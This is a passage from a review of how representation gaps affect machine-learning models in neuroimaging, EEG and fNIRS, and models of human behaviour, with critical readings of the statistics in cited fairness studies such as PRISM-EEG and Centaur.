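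The difference between methods probably comes from how they use their training scans. nnU-Net and CoTr make many altered copies of each scan by rotating it, changing its size, contrast and brightness, and adding blur and noise. They therefore train on a wider range of images than the participants alone provide. UNesT makes fewer kinds of changes and trained for 50 times as many rounds, so it had more chance to memorise details of its small sample. Danaee and colleagues suggest that the lack of varied copies explains the difference, but they didn't test this separately from the many other differences between the methods.

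### Classifiers for three brain disorders

Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2022), in *Bias in Machine Learning Models Can Be Significantly Mitigated by Careful Training*, report the most optimistic results from brain imaging. They trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism on large collections of scans with uneven mixes of people. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

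| Disorder | Example of imbalance | Baseline network | Same network, careful training | Ensemble, scans only | Ensemble, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 8.8% African American | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.935 | 0.968 |
| Schizophrenia | 37.4% women | 0.806 | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.866 |
| Autism | 13% women | 0.572 | 0.565 | 0.631 | 0.663 |

Careful training meant filling in and flagging missing values, putting the inputs on comparable scales, and tuning the model settings. The ensembles combined several kinds of model. One version used only scans, and the other also used demographic, clinical and genetic data and cognitive test scores.

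The team compared AUC by sex, age, race and source study for each disorder, except race for autism. The baseline network had significant gaps in seven of the eleven comparisons, and the ensembles had none. For example, the baseline was more accurate for women in Alzheimer's disease and for men in schizophrenia. Preprocessing alone removed the gaps, while tuning the settings made the models more accurate.

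None of the baseline's seven gaps was between racial groups, so the study gives no example of careful training removing a significant racial gap in AUC. The baseline did worse for Alzheimer's patients over 80, people with schizophrenia over 35 and people with autism under 20, even though these were not the smallest age groups.

"No significant gap" is also a weak standard here. Wang and colleagues had only five test sets and set the significance threshold at 1%. At that threshold, a gap between two groups is significant only if it exceeds about 2.1 times the standard deviation of AUC across test sets. The schizophrenia ensemble's overall AUC had a standard deviation of 0.026, so the test could miss a difference of 0.05 between men and women. In the carefully trained Alzheimer's network, the remaining difference between the sexes was large by the usual convention for effect sizes, but not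 significant.

Other evidence in the paper is stronger because it compares the models directly. The ensembles had significantly smaller differences than the baseline in demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of people in each group. They also did better on equalised odds, which requires a model to identify the same share of ill people and clear the same share of healthy people in each group. The results for autism are less informative because a model that barely beats chance for anyone can't be much less accurate for one group.

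*Reply to Holm et al* (2023), a response to a letter about the paper, repeats that well-known safeguards against poor generalisation can reduce bias. Balanced data alone may not reduce it. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) cites work by Klingenberg and colleagues, whose Alzheimer's classifier was markedly more accurate for women even though they trained it on a sex-balanced sample.

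Careful retraining left one gap in the schizophrenia network, whose accuracy still differed significantly between studies, perhaps because the studies had recruited different kinds of patients. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* reports a similar weakness. It compared its model's accuracy by age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer for cancer, fluid build-up, swelling and dementia. The gaps were mostly small, but they were larger between manufacturers for two of the three types of scan. Siemens machines had produced most of the pretraining scans. This is a representation gap between machines, but it could become one between groups of people if hospitals serving different communities use different scanners.

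Models may also do worse in places that supplied no training data. *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) identifies uneven sampling as one influence on how well these diagnostic models generalise. Wang and colleagues' test was easier because their test participants came from the same collections as the training data. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* covers four study populations in different countries and reports that standard methods regularly produced biased models. Corrections could reduce the bias, but no single model gave equal outcomes everywhere.

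### Removing a group from the training data

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, went further and removed most or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, while keeping the group's full share in the test data. They used seven datasets, including one that they used twice with different groups. Their main measure was the equal opportunity gap, the difference between groups in the share of actual positives that a model correctly identifies. A positive meant a high income, a low crime rate or the presence of a disease, depending on the dataset.

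In a second experiment, the team kept everyone in the training data but changed some of the disadvantaged group's labels from positive to negative. This imitates label bias, where the recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group.

| Dataset | Disadvantaged group (share) | Gap with full data | Gap with group removed | Gap with 20% of positives relabelled | Gap with all positives relabelled | Proxy strength |
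|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Women (32%) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income) | Unmarried people (52%) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | African Americans (40%) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (local crime rates) | Non-white (42%) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment) | Non-white (11%) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
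| German (credit risk) | Aged 25 or under (19%) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays) | Women (46%) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs) | Dark skin (14%) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing a whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight tests, those for women in the income and X-ray data. Even in the income data, keeping a fifth of the women held the gap at 0.09. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation in training data as a cause of unfairness.

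The tests with small groups are weak support for this conclusion. The models fitted one rule to everyone, and removing a small group changes such a rule little. In the two-slope example, removing a 10% minority raises its excess error only from 0.29 to 0.36, even though the true slopes differ. If the minority made up half the data, removing it would raise its excess error from 0.09 to 0.36. The four tests in which the removed group made up 40% or more of the data are therefore more convincing. In three of those the gap shrank slightly, and in the X-ray data it grew by 0.05.

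A stable gap also doesn't mean that a model is fair, or even equally accurate for everyone. The income model had a gap of 0.36 even with unmarried people fully represented. About 45% of married people in the data had high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people, which gave the model a basis for predicting low incomes for unmarried people. Adding more unmarried people with the same share of high incomes would not change that.

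### Biased labels and proxies

Label bias did more damage than underrepresentation. Relabelling a fifth of the high-income women widened the gap to 0.21, as wide as when every woman was removed from the data. Relabelling all of a group's positives is an extreme case, because it trains a model to predict that nobody in the group has the outcome. But relabelling only 20% of them significantly widened the gap in four of the eight tests.

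The harm depended on proxies, which are inputs that reveal a person's group. None of the models had the group as an input. To measure how strong the proxies were, the team trained a second model to guess each person's group from the same inputs and calculated its AUC. In the X-ray data, this second model could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly.

Strong proxies for group membership let a model apply false labels to the group they came from. If an X-ray shows that a patient is a woman, and ill women are often falsely labelled healthy, the model can learn to find less disease in women while remaining accurate for men. With weak proxies, the model can't easily separate the groups, so the false labels affect its predictions for everyone. This happened in the employment data. As the number of false labels grew, the model found fewer true positives among white people too, so the gap between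 the groups stayed small.

Removing the strongest proxies from the income data made the gap less sensitive to false labels. Doing this can make a model fairer between groups, but it does not correct the labels.

Ceccon and colleagues also argue that, when some labels are biased, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. With 20% of the positives relabelled, leaving the group out reduced the average gap in six of the eight tests. Most of these reductions were well within the variation between training runs. The clearest reduction, 0.13 for unmarried people, is hard to attribute to the false labels, because leaving this group out also reduced the gap by 0.07 when the labels were unchanged.

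Ceccon and colleagues proposed a way to detect label bias, as part of a data profile for uses such as documentation under the EU AI Act. It checks whether a model separates positives from negatives less well in one group. In nearly every dataset, the measure rose as they added false labels, though it barely moved for COMPAS. Noisier inputs could produce the same result. In brain data, for instance, a group whose members moved more in the scanner could appear to have biased labels. The team acknowledges that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that correctly record a difference between groups.

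None of the seven datasets contains brain scans or psychological tests, so they provide limited evidence about models in those fields. The non-image datasets have at most 127 inputs, while connectivity scans can supply more than 60,000 for each of a few thousand people. A model with so many inputs is harder to fit, so losing part of the sample may harm it more. The outcomes were also yes-or-no categories rather than scores on a scale.

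The results on proxies may carry over more easily. Han and colleagues could tell Black from white HCP participants using connectivity alone, with up to 85% accuracy, so brain scans seem to contain fairly strong proxies for race.

### Why the results differ

The models in the studies learned different kinds of relations. In the segmentation study, one anatomist drew every outline, presumably by the same rules for all participants. A method that learned those rules from white participants could apply them to Black participants, as nnU-Net did. ANTs depends more on finding atlases that resemble the new brain, so differences in anatomy can reduce its accuracy even when the outlining rules are the same.

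Schooling and language can also affect test scores, so a brain measure may not relate to a score in the same way in every group. This would explain why adding white children to the training data worsened some of Li and colleagues' predictions for Black children.

Other factors can cause a gap in model performance between groups, however balanced the dataset is. In *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes relate to individual characteristics?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined prediction errors for more than 100 behavioural measures in 5,494 people from two groups of young people and one of young adults. Head movement, head size and shape, and sex or gender were consistently related to errors on multiple measures.

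Researchers can't know how much harm leaving a group out would do until they have data from that group. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend reserving scarce, high-quality data from disadvantaged groups for testing models before using it to train them. This makes sense when extra training data would change a model little, because testing on a few hundred people can still reveal a large gap in performance. It would waste useful training data in cases like Li and colleagues' study, where training on Black children improved predictions for them.

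### When removing group information creates a gap

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that removing every trace of group membership from what a model learns can create new unfairness when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. The removal is meant to keep the model from using proxies to treat groups differently.

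A model with no information about group membership must flag the same share of people in each group. Suppose 30 of 100 people in one group have a disease and 10 of 100 in another, and that the model flags the 20 people with the highest scores in each. Even if it ranks everyone perfectly within each group, it misses 10 of the 30 ill people in the first group and raises 10 false alarms in the second. In general, if $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the true rates in the two groups and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the model's error rates, then

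$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

Here both sides equal 0.20, so no model that flags equal shares could do better overall.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tables of personal or community data and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half of the positive cases from the group with fewer of them, to widen the difference between the groups' rates of positive cases. They then compared an ordinary model with one that removed as much group information as possible. A third model removed group information only among people with the same outcome, so it could still reflect a difference in how common the outcome was. The gaps below are violations of equalised odds.

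| Dataset | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, information removed | Gap, ordinary model | Gap, information removed | Gap, removed within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
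| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Removing group information reduced accuracy in all seven datasets and widened the gap between groups in four. The gap narrowed in the X-ray tasks, perhaps because the method removed only part of the information. Another model could still predict a patient's sex from what was left, with an AUC of just over 0.6, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier successes with this approach also came from incomplete removal, and that removing some unnecessary group information can help where removing all of it would do harm.

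The X-ray models' predicted risks also came to match the actual rates less equally in the two groups. For fluid in the lungs, this calibration gap rose from 0.01 to 0.10.

Removing the information within each outcome worked better. It kept AUC within 0.03 of the ordinary model and reduced the gap in six of seven datasets. The exception, Communities and Crime, had fewer than 80 examples in one group. Calibration still worsened in most datasets, and the method can hide real differences in severity. If ill patients in one group tend to be sicker, the method may give the same representation to a severe case in that group and a milder case in the other.

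This second method also relies on the recorded outcomes, so it can't correct false labels. Since Alzheimer's disease is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, a model that had to flag equal shares of both groups would tend to miss more cases among Black patients. But if tests wrongly label some people with little schooling as having dementia, a model that can detect schooling from a scan will learn that mistake. To decide whether to keep or remove the information, researchers would need to check the diagnoses against evidence that doesn't depend on the tests, such as scans for the proteins that mark the disease.

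## Brain-wave recordings and the people missing from them

Quality checks on brain scans remove more Black children than white children because of head movement. Hair and skin can cause a similar loss with sensors worn on the head. EEG electrodes need close contact with the scalp, as do the light sensors of functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood oxygen. Most caps work best with thin, straight hair, so researchers often turn away people with coarse, curly or braided hair, or discard their recordings. Developers then pretrain EEG foundation models mostly on archives from Europe and North America. One team tested whether adding South Asian patients would help, but its largest result is based on 20 people.

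### How hair and skin weaken the signal

Salty gel or liquid usually bridges the gap between an EEG electrode and the scalp. *Hair me out* (2022) explains that thick or curly hair can keep the gel from reaching the skin, which weakens the signal. Extra gel may run together and connect neighbouring electrodes. The cap also limits who can take part. According to *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity* (2024), many systems leave only a centimetre or two between electrode and scalp, too little for thick hair or raised braids.

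Skin colour matters for fNIRS because the method uses light. A source shines red and near-infrared light into the head, and a detector about 3 centimetres away measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs these wavelengths differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so changes in the returning light show changes in blood oxygen. The light crosses the hair and skin twice, and melanin, the pigment in both, absorbs some of it.

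In principle, a constant loss of light should not bias the result. If hair and skin let through only a fraction $c$ of the light, that fraction cancels when researchers compare the intensity during a task, $I_1$, with the intensity at rest, $I_0$:

$$-\log\frac{c\,I_1}{c\,I_0} = -\log\frac{I_1}{I_0}$$

But the detector's own noise does not decrease with the light, so the signal is harder to detect. Kwasa, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic reporting and phenotypic exclusion in fNIRS*, also suspect that melanin distorts the estimates in ways that do not cancel out, though they knew of no measurements of this.

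Yücel, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Hair and Skin Characteristics on Signal Quality*, measured the loss of light in 115 adults. On the forehead, where there is no hair, the signal was weaker in people with darker skin, so moving hair out of the way can't solve the whole problem. At the sides and back of the head, darker skin, darker hair and thicker strands each contributed to the loss. The light reaching detectors at the side of the head fell about 26-fold from nearly the lightest to nearly the darkest skin in the sample, although that figure is not adjusted for differences in hair. *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data* (2026) reports more bad channels in people with darker skin and in people with black or red hair, whatever the hair's texture.

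Better detectors can solve much of this problem. Yücel and colleagues divided their participants into five groups by a score that combines skin pigment with hair colour, curl and thickness. They calculated how many channels (each a light source paired with a detector) would meet a common quality rule with detectors of different sensitivity.

| Group | Share of sample | Channels kept, sensitive detector | Channels kept, detector 20 times less sensitive |
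|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest, finest, straightest) | 9.7% | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 96% | 88% |
| 3 | 41.1% | 97% | 74% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 91% | 65% |
| 5 (darkest, thickest, curliest) | 8.1% | 89% | 50% |

An exclusion rule can turn this gradual loss into an all-or-nothing one. With the less sensitive detector, a study that drops anyone with fewer than 70% usable channels would keep a typical member of group 3 but lose typical members of groups 4 and 5.

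Signals from channels that pass quality checks can still vary with a person's hair. In a study by Yücel and colleagues, participants squeezed a ball while the team measured the rise in blood oxygen. The measured rise was smaller in people with thicker strands of hair and larger in people with darker hair, even after the team had dropped noisy channels. A model trained on such data could treat differences caused by hair as differences in the brain.

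### Who drops out before the analysis

Ricard, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting racially exclusionary practices in the acquisition and analyses of neuroimaging data*, argue that standard methods exclude people even when nobody intends it. They cite a survey in which nearly half of EEG researchers had recorded fewer than five Black participants. Hair is also a barrier in MRI, because afros, locs and braids may not fit inside the head coil, and some hair extensions contain metal. Ricard and colleagues suggest that the fMRI signal may also differ by race, since high blood pressure and diabetes alter blood vessels and are more common among Black Americans. They give no measurement of this effect, and it is unlikely to have caused the gaps in ABCD, whose participants were 9 and 10 years old.

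Some EEG studies explicitly exclude people because of their hair. Cruse, Razaie and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation*, examined 76 EEG studies advertised to students at the University of Birmingham in England and found that 42 listed hair texture as a reason for exclusion, with wording such as "No afro/thick hair". In a survey of 200 people at the university, 48% of white respondents and 21% of Black respondents had taken part in EEG research, though the paper's own counts for white respondents (57 of 109) give 52%. The advertisements are stronger evidence than the survey, because only 24 Black people answered it and respondents were self-selected. Some Black students wrote that they expected rejection because of their braids or had stopped volunteering after one refusal, and counts of discarded recordings don't include people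 who never sign up.

Published papers rarely report enough to calculate the loss. Kwasa and colleagues reviewed 177 fNIRS papers but could not compare exclusion rates between groups because so few reported the necessary details. Only three papers gave participants' race or ethnicity, and three gave their skin pigmentation. Just 69 mentioned whether researchers had excluded anyone, and four of those named hair as the main cause. Reporting is somewhat better in EEG research with children. *Generalizability of developmental EEG* covers 700 papers, of which 28% reported race. Where the information was available, 78% of participants were white.

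Discarding recordings also makes models look fairer in tests than they are. Suppose 95% of one group and 70% of another have usable recordings, and a model is right for 80% of those people in each group. A test on the cleaned data would find no performance gap, but in a clinic the model would give a correct answer to 76% of the first group and 56% of the second.

### Electrodes, braids and better detectors

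Engineers have tried changing the electrodes. *Novel Electrodes for Reliable EEG Recordings on Coarse and Curly Hair* (Etienne, Laroia and colleagues, 2020) describes combining cornrows with a new electrode that clips into place. *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups* (Fakorede, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combination cut the electrical resistance between electrode and scalp more than tenfold. It also describes an infant net with taller supports under its sensors, which improved recordings from South African babies with curly or tightly coiled hair.

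Fakorede and colleagues tested a full recording procedure on 17 white adults and 17 adults from other racial and ethnic groups, nine of whom had textured hair. They used eight dry electrodes with brush-like prongs that part the hair, nearly all placed along the midline of the head. Before the session, researchers from similar backgrounds talked with Black and Asian participants about their hair and advised those with braids how to leave the midline exposed. Participants then responded to sounds while sitting and standing. The team discarded 8.3% of the white group's data and 9.9% of the other group's.

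The groups' measurement errors also counted as equivalent in 16 of 18 comparisons, or 15 of 18 when the comparison group included only people with textured hair. But the definition of "equivalent" was generous. For the size of the brain's response, it allowed a difference of 1.64 microvolts. The white group's average error for the most common sound, when seated, was 0.60, so the comparison group's error could have been three times as large and still counted as equivalent. Its actual error was 0.74, which is more reassuring than the test result. The study can't show how much of the success came from the electrodes, the hairstyles or the conversations, because nobody in it wore an ordinary cap.

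Good EEG recordings from Black women may not require special equipment. *Open Communication Can Lead to Equivalent EEG Data Quality for Black Women* (2026) attributes good recordings to following current advice on recruitment and preparation. For *Implementation of mobile EEG for resting-state and visual evoked potentials* (2025), researchers in rural Ethiopia used dry electrodes, asked mothers to style their children's hair in low braids, and started recording only once 26 channels had a good signal.

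Cruse and colleagues doubt that electrodes made only for Afro-textured hair will solve the problem in countries where most people aren't Black, because using a second system for some participants would confuse differences between people with differences between systems. Braiding also has drawbacks, since some electrodes land where a braid meets the scalp, and restyling hair for a single session asks a lot of a volunteer. Cruse and colleagues suggest inviting people back when they next have a suitable hairstyle.

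They also worked with Muslim students who wear a hijab, for whom the obstacle is often that a man might be in the room when they uncover their hair. A different electrode would not solve this, so they employ a woman to fit the cap in private, after which the participant can wrap a light hijab over it.

In *Developing Best Practices for Inclusion in fNIRS Research*, Simmons, Abdurokhmonova and colleagues (2026) tried parting, pinning, gelling and braiding hair around the fNIRS sensors on 19 Black adults and children. Signal quality improved by 50% on average. In the adults, the team prepared the hair mainly on the right side of the head and used the left for comparison. The prepared side had about six fewer poor channels out of roughly 22.

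The benefit depended on how participants' hair was styled when they arrived. Among six adults with loose afros, the prepared side had 5% to 59% more usable channels than the other side. For four adults with box braids or locs, the difference was between −5% and 5%. Their hairstyles may already have left enough scalp exposed, or the researchers may have been unable to expose more without undoing the braids or locs. Preparation took between 30 minutes and three hours, so researchers who want to include everyone have to plan for that time. Simmons and colleagues paid participants for the extra time, and a team member experienced in styling Afro-textured hair did the preparation.

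More careful fitting helps in general. Yücel and colleagues recorded each person first after less than a minute of adjustment and again after thorough adjustment. At the back of the head, an index of contact between sensor and scalp rose from 0.63 to 0.76, out of a maximum of 1. They give this result only for the whole sample, so it is unclear whether people with thick or curly hair gained more than others. Tests of these remedies show that they improve recordings for the people they are meant for, but rarely show whether they close the gap with everyone else.

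Researchers also have no agreed standard for when a recording is good enough. Guidance from the Society for Psychophysiological Research (SPR, 2025) recommends hairstyles for different curl types and suggests checking for bias with the signal-to-noise ratio, but notes that acceptable values remain unclear. Yücel and colleagues propose that every shared fNIRS dataset include a table of participants' hair and skin characteristics, which would let others measure the loss across many studies.

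### Pretraining on South Asian patients

An EEG foundation model learns from whichever recordings remain after these steps. Hanley and colleagues describe a pilot in which a company and the Cleveland Clinic are using such a model to assist neurologists in intensive care. They also cite a model that learned to detect early Alzheimer's disease from only five labelled examples. When a hospital adapts a model with so few examples, nearly everything the model has learned comes from its pretraining data.

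In *PRISM*, Lahiri, Runwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters whose recordings a model is pretrained on. Their model, PRISM-EEG, is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings. They pretrained two versions with the same architecture and settings, hiding 55% of each recording. The narrow version used an archive from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia and a public dataset of imagined movement. The broad version used the same data plus 4,170 hours of clinical recordings, made on several brands of machine, from 9,663 South Asian patients.

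They then adapted both versions to six standard tasks in two ways. In the first, they froze the pretrained encoder and trained only a small classifier on top of it. In the second, called fine-tuning, they trained the whole model. The scores are balanced accuracy.

| Task (score from guessing) | Frozen, narrow | Frozen, broad | Fine-tuned, narrow | Fine-tuned, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia (0.50) | 0.554 | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.545 |
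| Imagined movement, BCI-IV-2a (0.25) | 0.481 | 0.507 | 0.542 | 0.543 |
| Sleep stages (0.20) | 0.682 | 0.679 | 0.703 | 0.673 |
| Imagined movement, PhysioNet (0.25) | 0.604 | 0.593 | 0.631 | 0.640 |
| Abnormal recordings, Siena (0.50) | 0.650 | 0.638 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Mental arithmetic (0.50) | 0.576 | 0.649 | at most 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Epilepsy or a mimic (0.50) | – | – | 0.484 | 0.607 |

With the encoder frozen, the version pretrained on narrow data did better on four of the six standard tasks, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on diverse data matched or beat it on five. Lahiri and colleagues conclude that narrow pretraining suits familiar benchmarks, while diverse pretraining produces a model that adapts better.

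The sizes of the differences give this conclusion little support. With a frozen encoder, the narrow version led on four tasks by 0.003 to 0.021, but the broad version led on two by larger margins and had the higher average (0.600 against 0.591). After fine-tuning, both versions averaged 0.628 over the first five tasks. The team reports one pretrained model of each kind and no repeat runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

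Lahiri and colleagues also compared PRISM-EEG with REVE, a model pretrained on 92 datasets, mostly from Europe and North America. PRISM-EEG scored higher in three of four comparisons on imagined movement, which they take as evidence that well-chosen, diverse data can replace quantity. But adding the South Asian data changed the fine-tuned scores on the same two movement tasks by only 0.001 and 0.009, so it can hardly explain leads over REVE of up to 0.18.

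### The epilepsy result

The last row of the table is the main evidence for diverse pretraining. Several conditions look like epilepsy, including fainting and psychogenic seizures, which have a psychological cause. Even specialists find it hard to distinguish these conditions from epilepsy using a routine recording made between seizures. Lahiri and colleagues collected recordings from 100 patients with epilepsy and 100 with a mimic, all from specialist hospitals in India. Doctors had confirmed each diagnosis using video monitoring and follow-up. The team trained on 170 patients, used ten to monitor training and tested on the remaining 20. The broad version scored 0.607, while the narrow version scored 0.484, which is no better than guessing.

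With ten test patients in each category, each patient accounts for 0.05 of the score, so the difference of 0.123 is equivalent to two or three people. Neither score is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that the team scored short segments of each recording instead of whole patients. Counting segments adds little information, because segments from one person resemble each other. For 20 people, a score of 0.607 has a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the broad version may also be no better than chance. Even if it corrected three of the narrow version's mistakes and made no new ones, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in four.

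Choices unrelated to population had effects of a similar size. On one movement task, changing the type of classifier on top of the broad version altered its score by up to 0.154. Lahiri and colleagues showed that two popular benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite orders because they divide and process the data differently.

A larger test could settle whether the difference is real. A test on about 200 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.123 if the two versions disagreed on 40% of them. The dataset already has 200 people, so the team could have repeated the training, holding out a different 20 each time until every patient had been in a test set, much as Li and colleagues did with HCP.

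If the difference is real, population is only one possible reason for it. The extra recordings came from the same region as the test patients, but they also came from several brands of machine, including the brand used for the test recordings. They averaged about 26 minutes per person and came from clinics, so they may have resembled the routine test recordings in other ways. The broad version also had more data overall. Lahiri and colleagues acknowledge that region and equipment changed together and that the match in region may have helped. They do not state whether any of the 200 patients were also in the pretraining data.

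These explanations lead to different advice. If the patients' background matters, developers need recordings from every population they mean to serve. If variety in equipment matters, recordings from many machines in one country might work just as well. If quantity matters, another 4,170 hours from Philadelphia would have helped just as much. Pretraining a third version on such data would have tested this.

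The study also has no comparable group of Western patients. The narrow version failed on Indian patients, but it might have failed on Americans too, simply because the task is hard. To show that a representation gap caused the failure, researchers would need to test both versions on both populations and calculate

$$(\text{broad} - \text{narrow})_{\text{India}} - (\text{broad} - \text{narrow})_{\text{US}}$$

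A clearly positive result would mean the added data helped Indian patients in particular, while a result near zero would mean the data helped everyone about equally or helped nobody.

Six of the seven authors work for NeuroDx, an Indian company in this field, which is another reason to want an independent test. The team has promised to release the 200 recordings, so other researchers should be able to run one.

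### Gaps between men and women

In *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection Using EEG Data*, Kwok, Cheong and colleagues (2025) trained up to three kinds of neural network on each of three small datasets, with 53 to 121 people in each, and compared the results for men and women. They describe their study as the first on fairness in detecting depression from EEG.

They found bias by two of their four criteria, one of which was statistical parity (also called demographic parity). But depression was more common among the women in all three datasets, so an accurate model has to flag a larger share of women and fail this criterion. The next table shows the results for one of the networks, Deep-Asymmetry.

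| Dataset | Women with depression | Men with depression | Women-to-men ratio in the data | Women-to-men ratio flagged by the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz | 62% | 46% | 1.35 | 1.32 | 98.5% |
| MODMA | 55% | 39% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 91.1% |
| Rest | 46% | 26% | 1.80 | 1.86 | 95.3% |

The model flagged women more often by roughly the amount that the diagnoses would predict. The models also often failed the equalised odds criterion, which Kwok and colleagues expressed as a ratio between the sexes. This ratio becomes unstable when false alarms are rare. One network that was 99.5% accurate on the Mumtaz data had an infinite ratio, apparently because it made no false alarms in one group. The networks identified similar shares of depressed men and women in every dataset, with ratios between 0.90 and 1.16 before any correction.

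Such high accuracy on so few people is a reason for caution. If segments from one person were in both the training and test data, a network could score well by recognising people instead of depression. Kwok and colleagues used the training and test splits that came with the datasets and do not say whether these kept each person's segments together.

The five corrections they tried gave mixed results, and some did harm. One method changes some of the training labels until depression is equally common in both sexes. With this method, one network trained on the MODMA data flagged almost identical shares of men and women, but its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 83.2%. Before the correction, it found depression somewhat more often in women than in men. Afterwards, it found depression in women only 73% as often as in men. Parikh and colleagues' results point to the same danger in forcing a model to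 flag equal shares.

Kwok and colleagues' networks each learned a single task, and there is even less evidence about bias in EEG foundation models. Lahiri and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether a broader population changes what such a model learns, and their study compares two versions of a model rather than two groups of patients. The developers of the MRI foundation model trained on New York scans did compare its accuracy by race and sex. An equivalent test for EEG would also need to include hair type, because people of the same race can have very different hair, and to count unusable recordings as failures. It would need to cover the equipment that makes recording possible, too. PRISM-EEG was pretrained on 19 standard electrode positions, only four of which were among the eight that Fakorede and colleagues used. The model can accept other layouts, but nobody has shown how accurate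 it would be with so few of the positions used in pretraining.

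## Models of human behaviour trained on psychology experiments

Since 2025, researchers have trained general models of human behaviour on the choices people make in psychology experiments. These models read text instead of brain recordings, so hair and head movement don't affect whose data they learn from. But most of the participants are still Western, and the papers that introduced the main models do not include accuracy by demographic group in their main results. The closest evidence comes from studies that test whether describing a person to a language model improves its predictions, and from studies that use language models to answer surveys in place of people.

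### How Centaur learns from experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur. This model is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on general text, with further training on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all rewritten as text. In one experiment, the text describes two slot machines, then lists each choice the participant made and the points it won. Each transcript covers one person's whole session.

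The team left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new trainable ones equal to 0.15% of its size. During training, the model predicted each of a person's responses from everything before it in the transcript. Only the responses counted towards the training error, so the model learned to predict people's choices rather than the wording of the instructions.

The score is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

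$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, and $N$ is the number of choices. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The score measures behavioural alignment, or how well a model predicts what people do.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They then tested it on experiments increasingly different from those in the training data. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models psychologists designed for particular tasks.

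| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options, a number not in training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's NLL of 0.44 means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur also beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments.

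These tests vary the task much more than the kind of person, so they give little evidence about how well Centaur works for people who are scarce in its training data. Another test used the Moral Machine, an online experiment about dilemmas for self-driving cars that drew participants from around the world, but the paper reports only one score for all participants combined.

### What an average score can hide

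Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 has a strong bias towards WEIRD participants, although it includes some cross-cultural studies. It also has little information about individuals, and the team hoped that later versions would add details such as age, personality and socioeconomic status. Without these, nobody can use Psych-101 alone to calculate representation gaps by age or social class, or to compare Centaur's accuracy between those groups.

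Centaur could predict a small group's choices much less well than everyone else's with little effect on its overall score. Suppose one group made 5% of the choices, and Centaur's NLL was 0.60 for that group and 0.43 for everyone else. The overall average would still be 0.44, but the model would typically give the choice a participant made a probability of only 55% in the smaller group, compared with 65% in the larger one.

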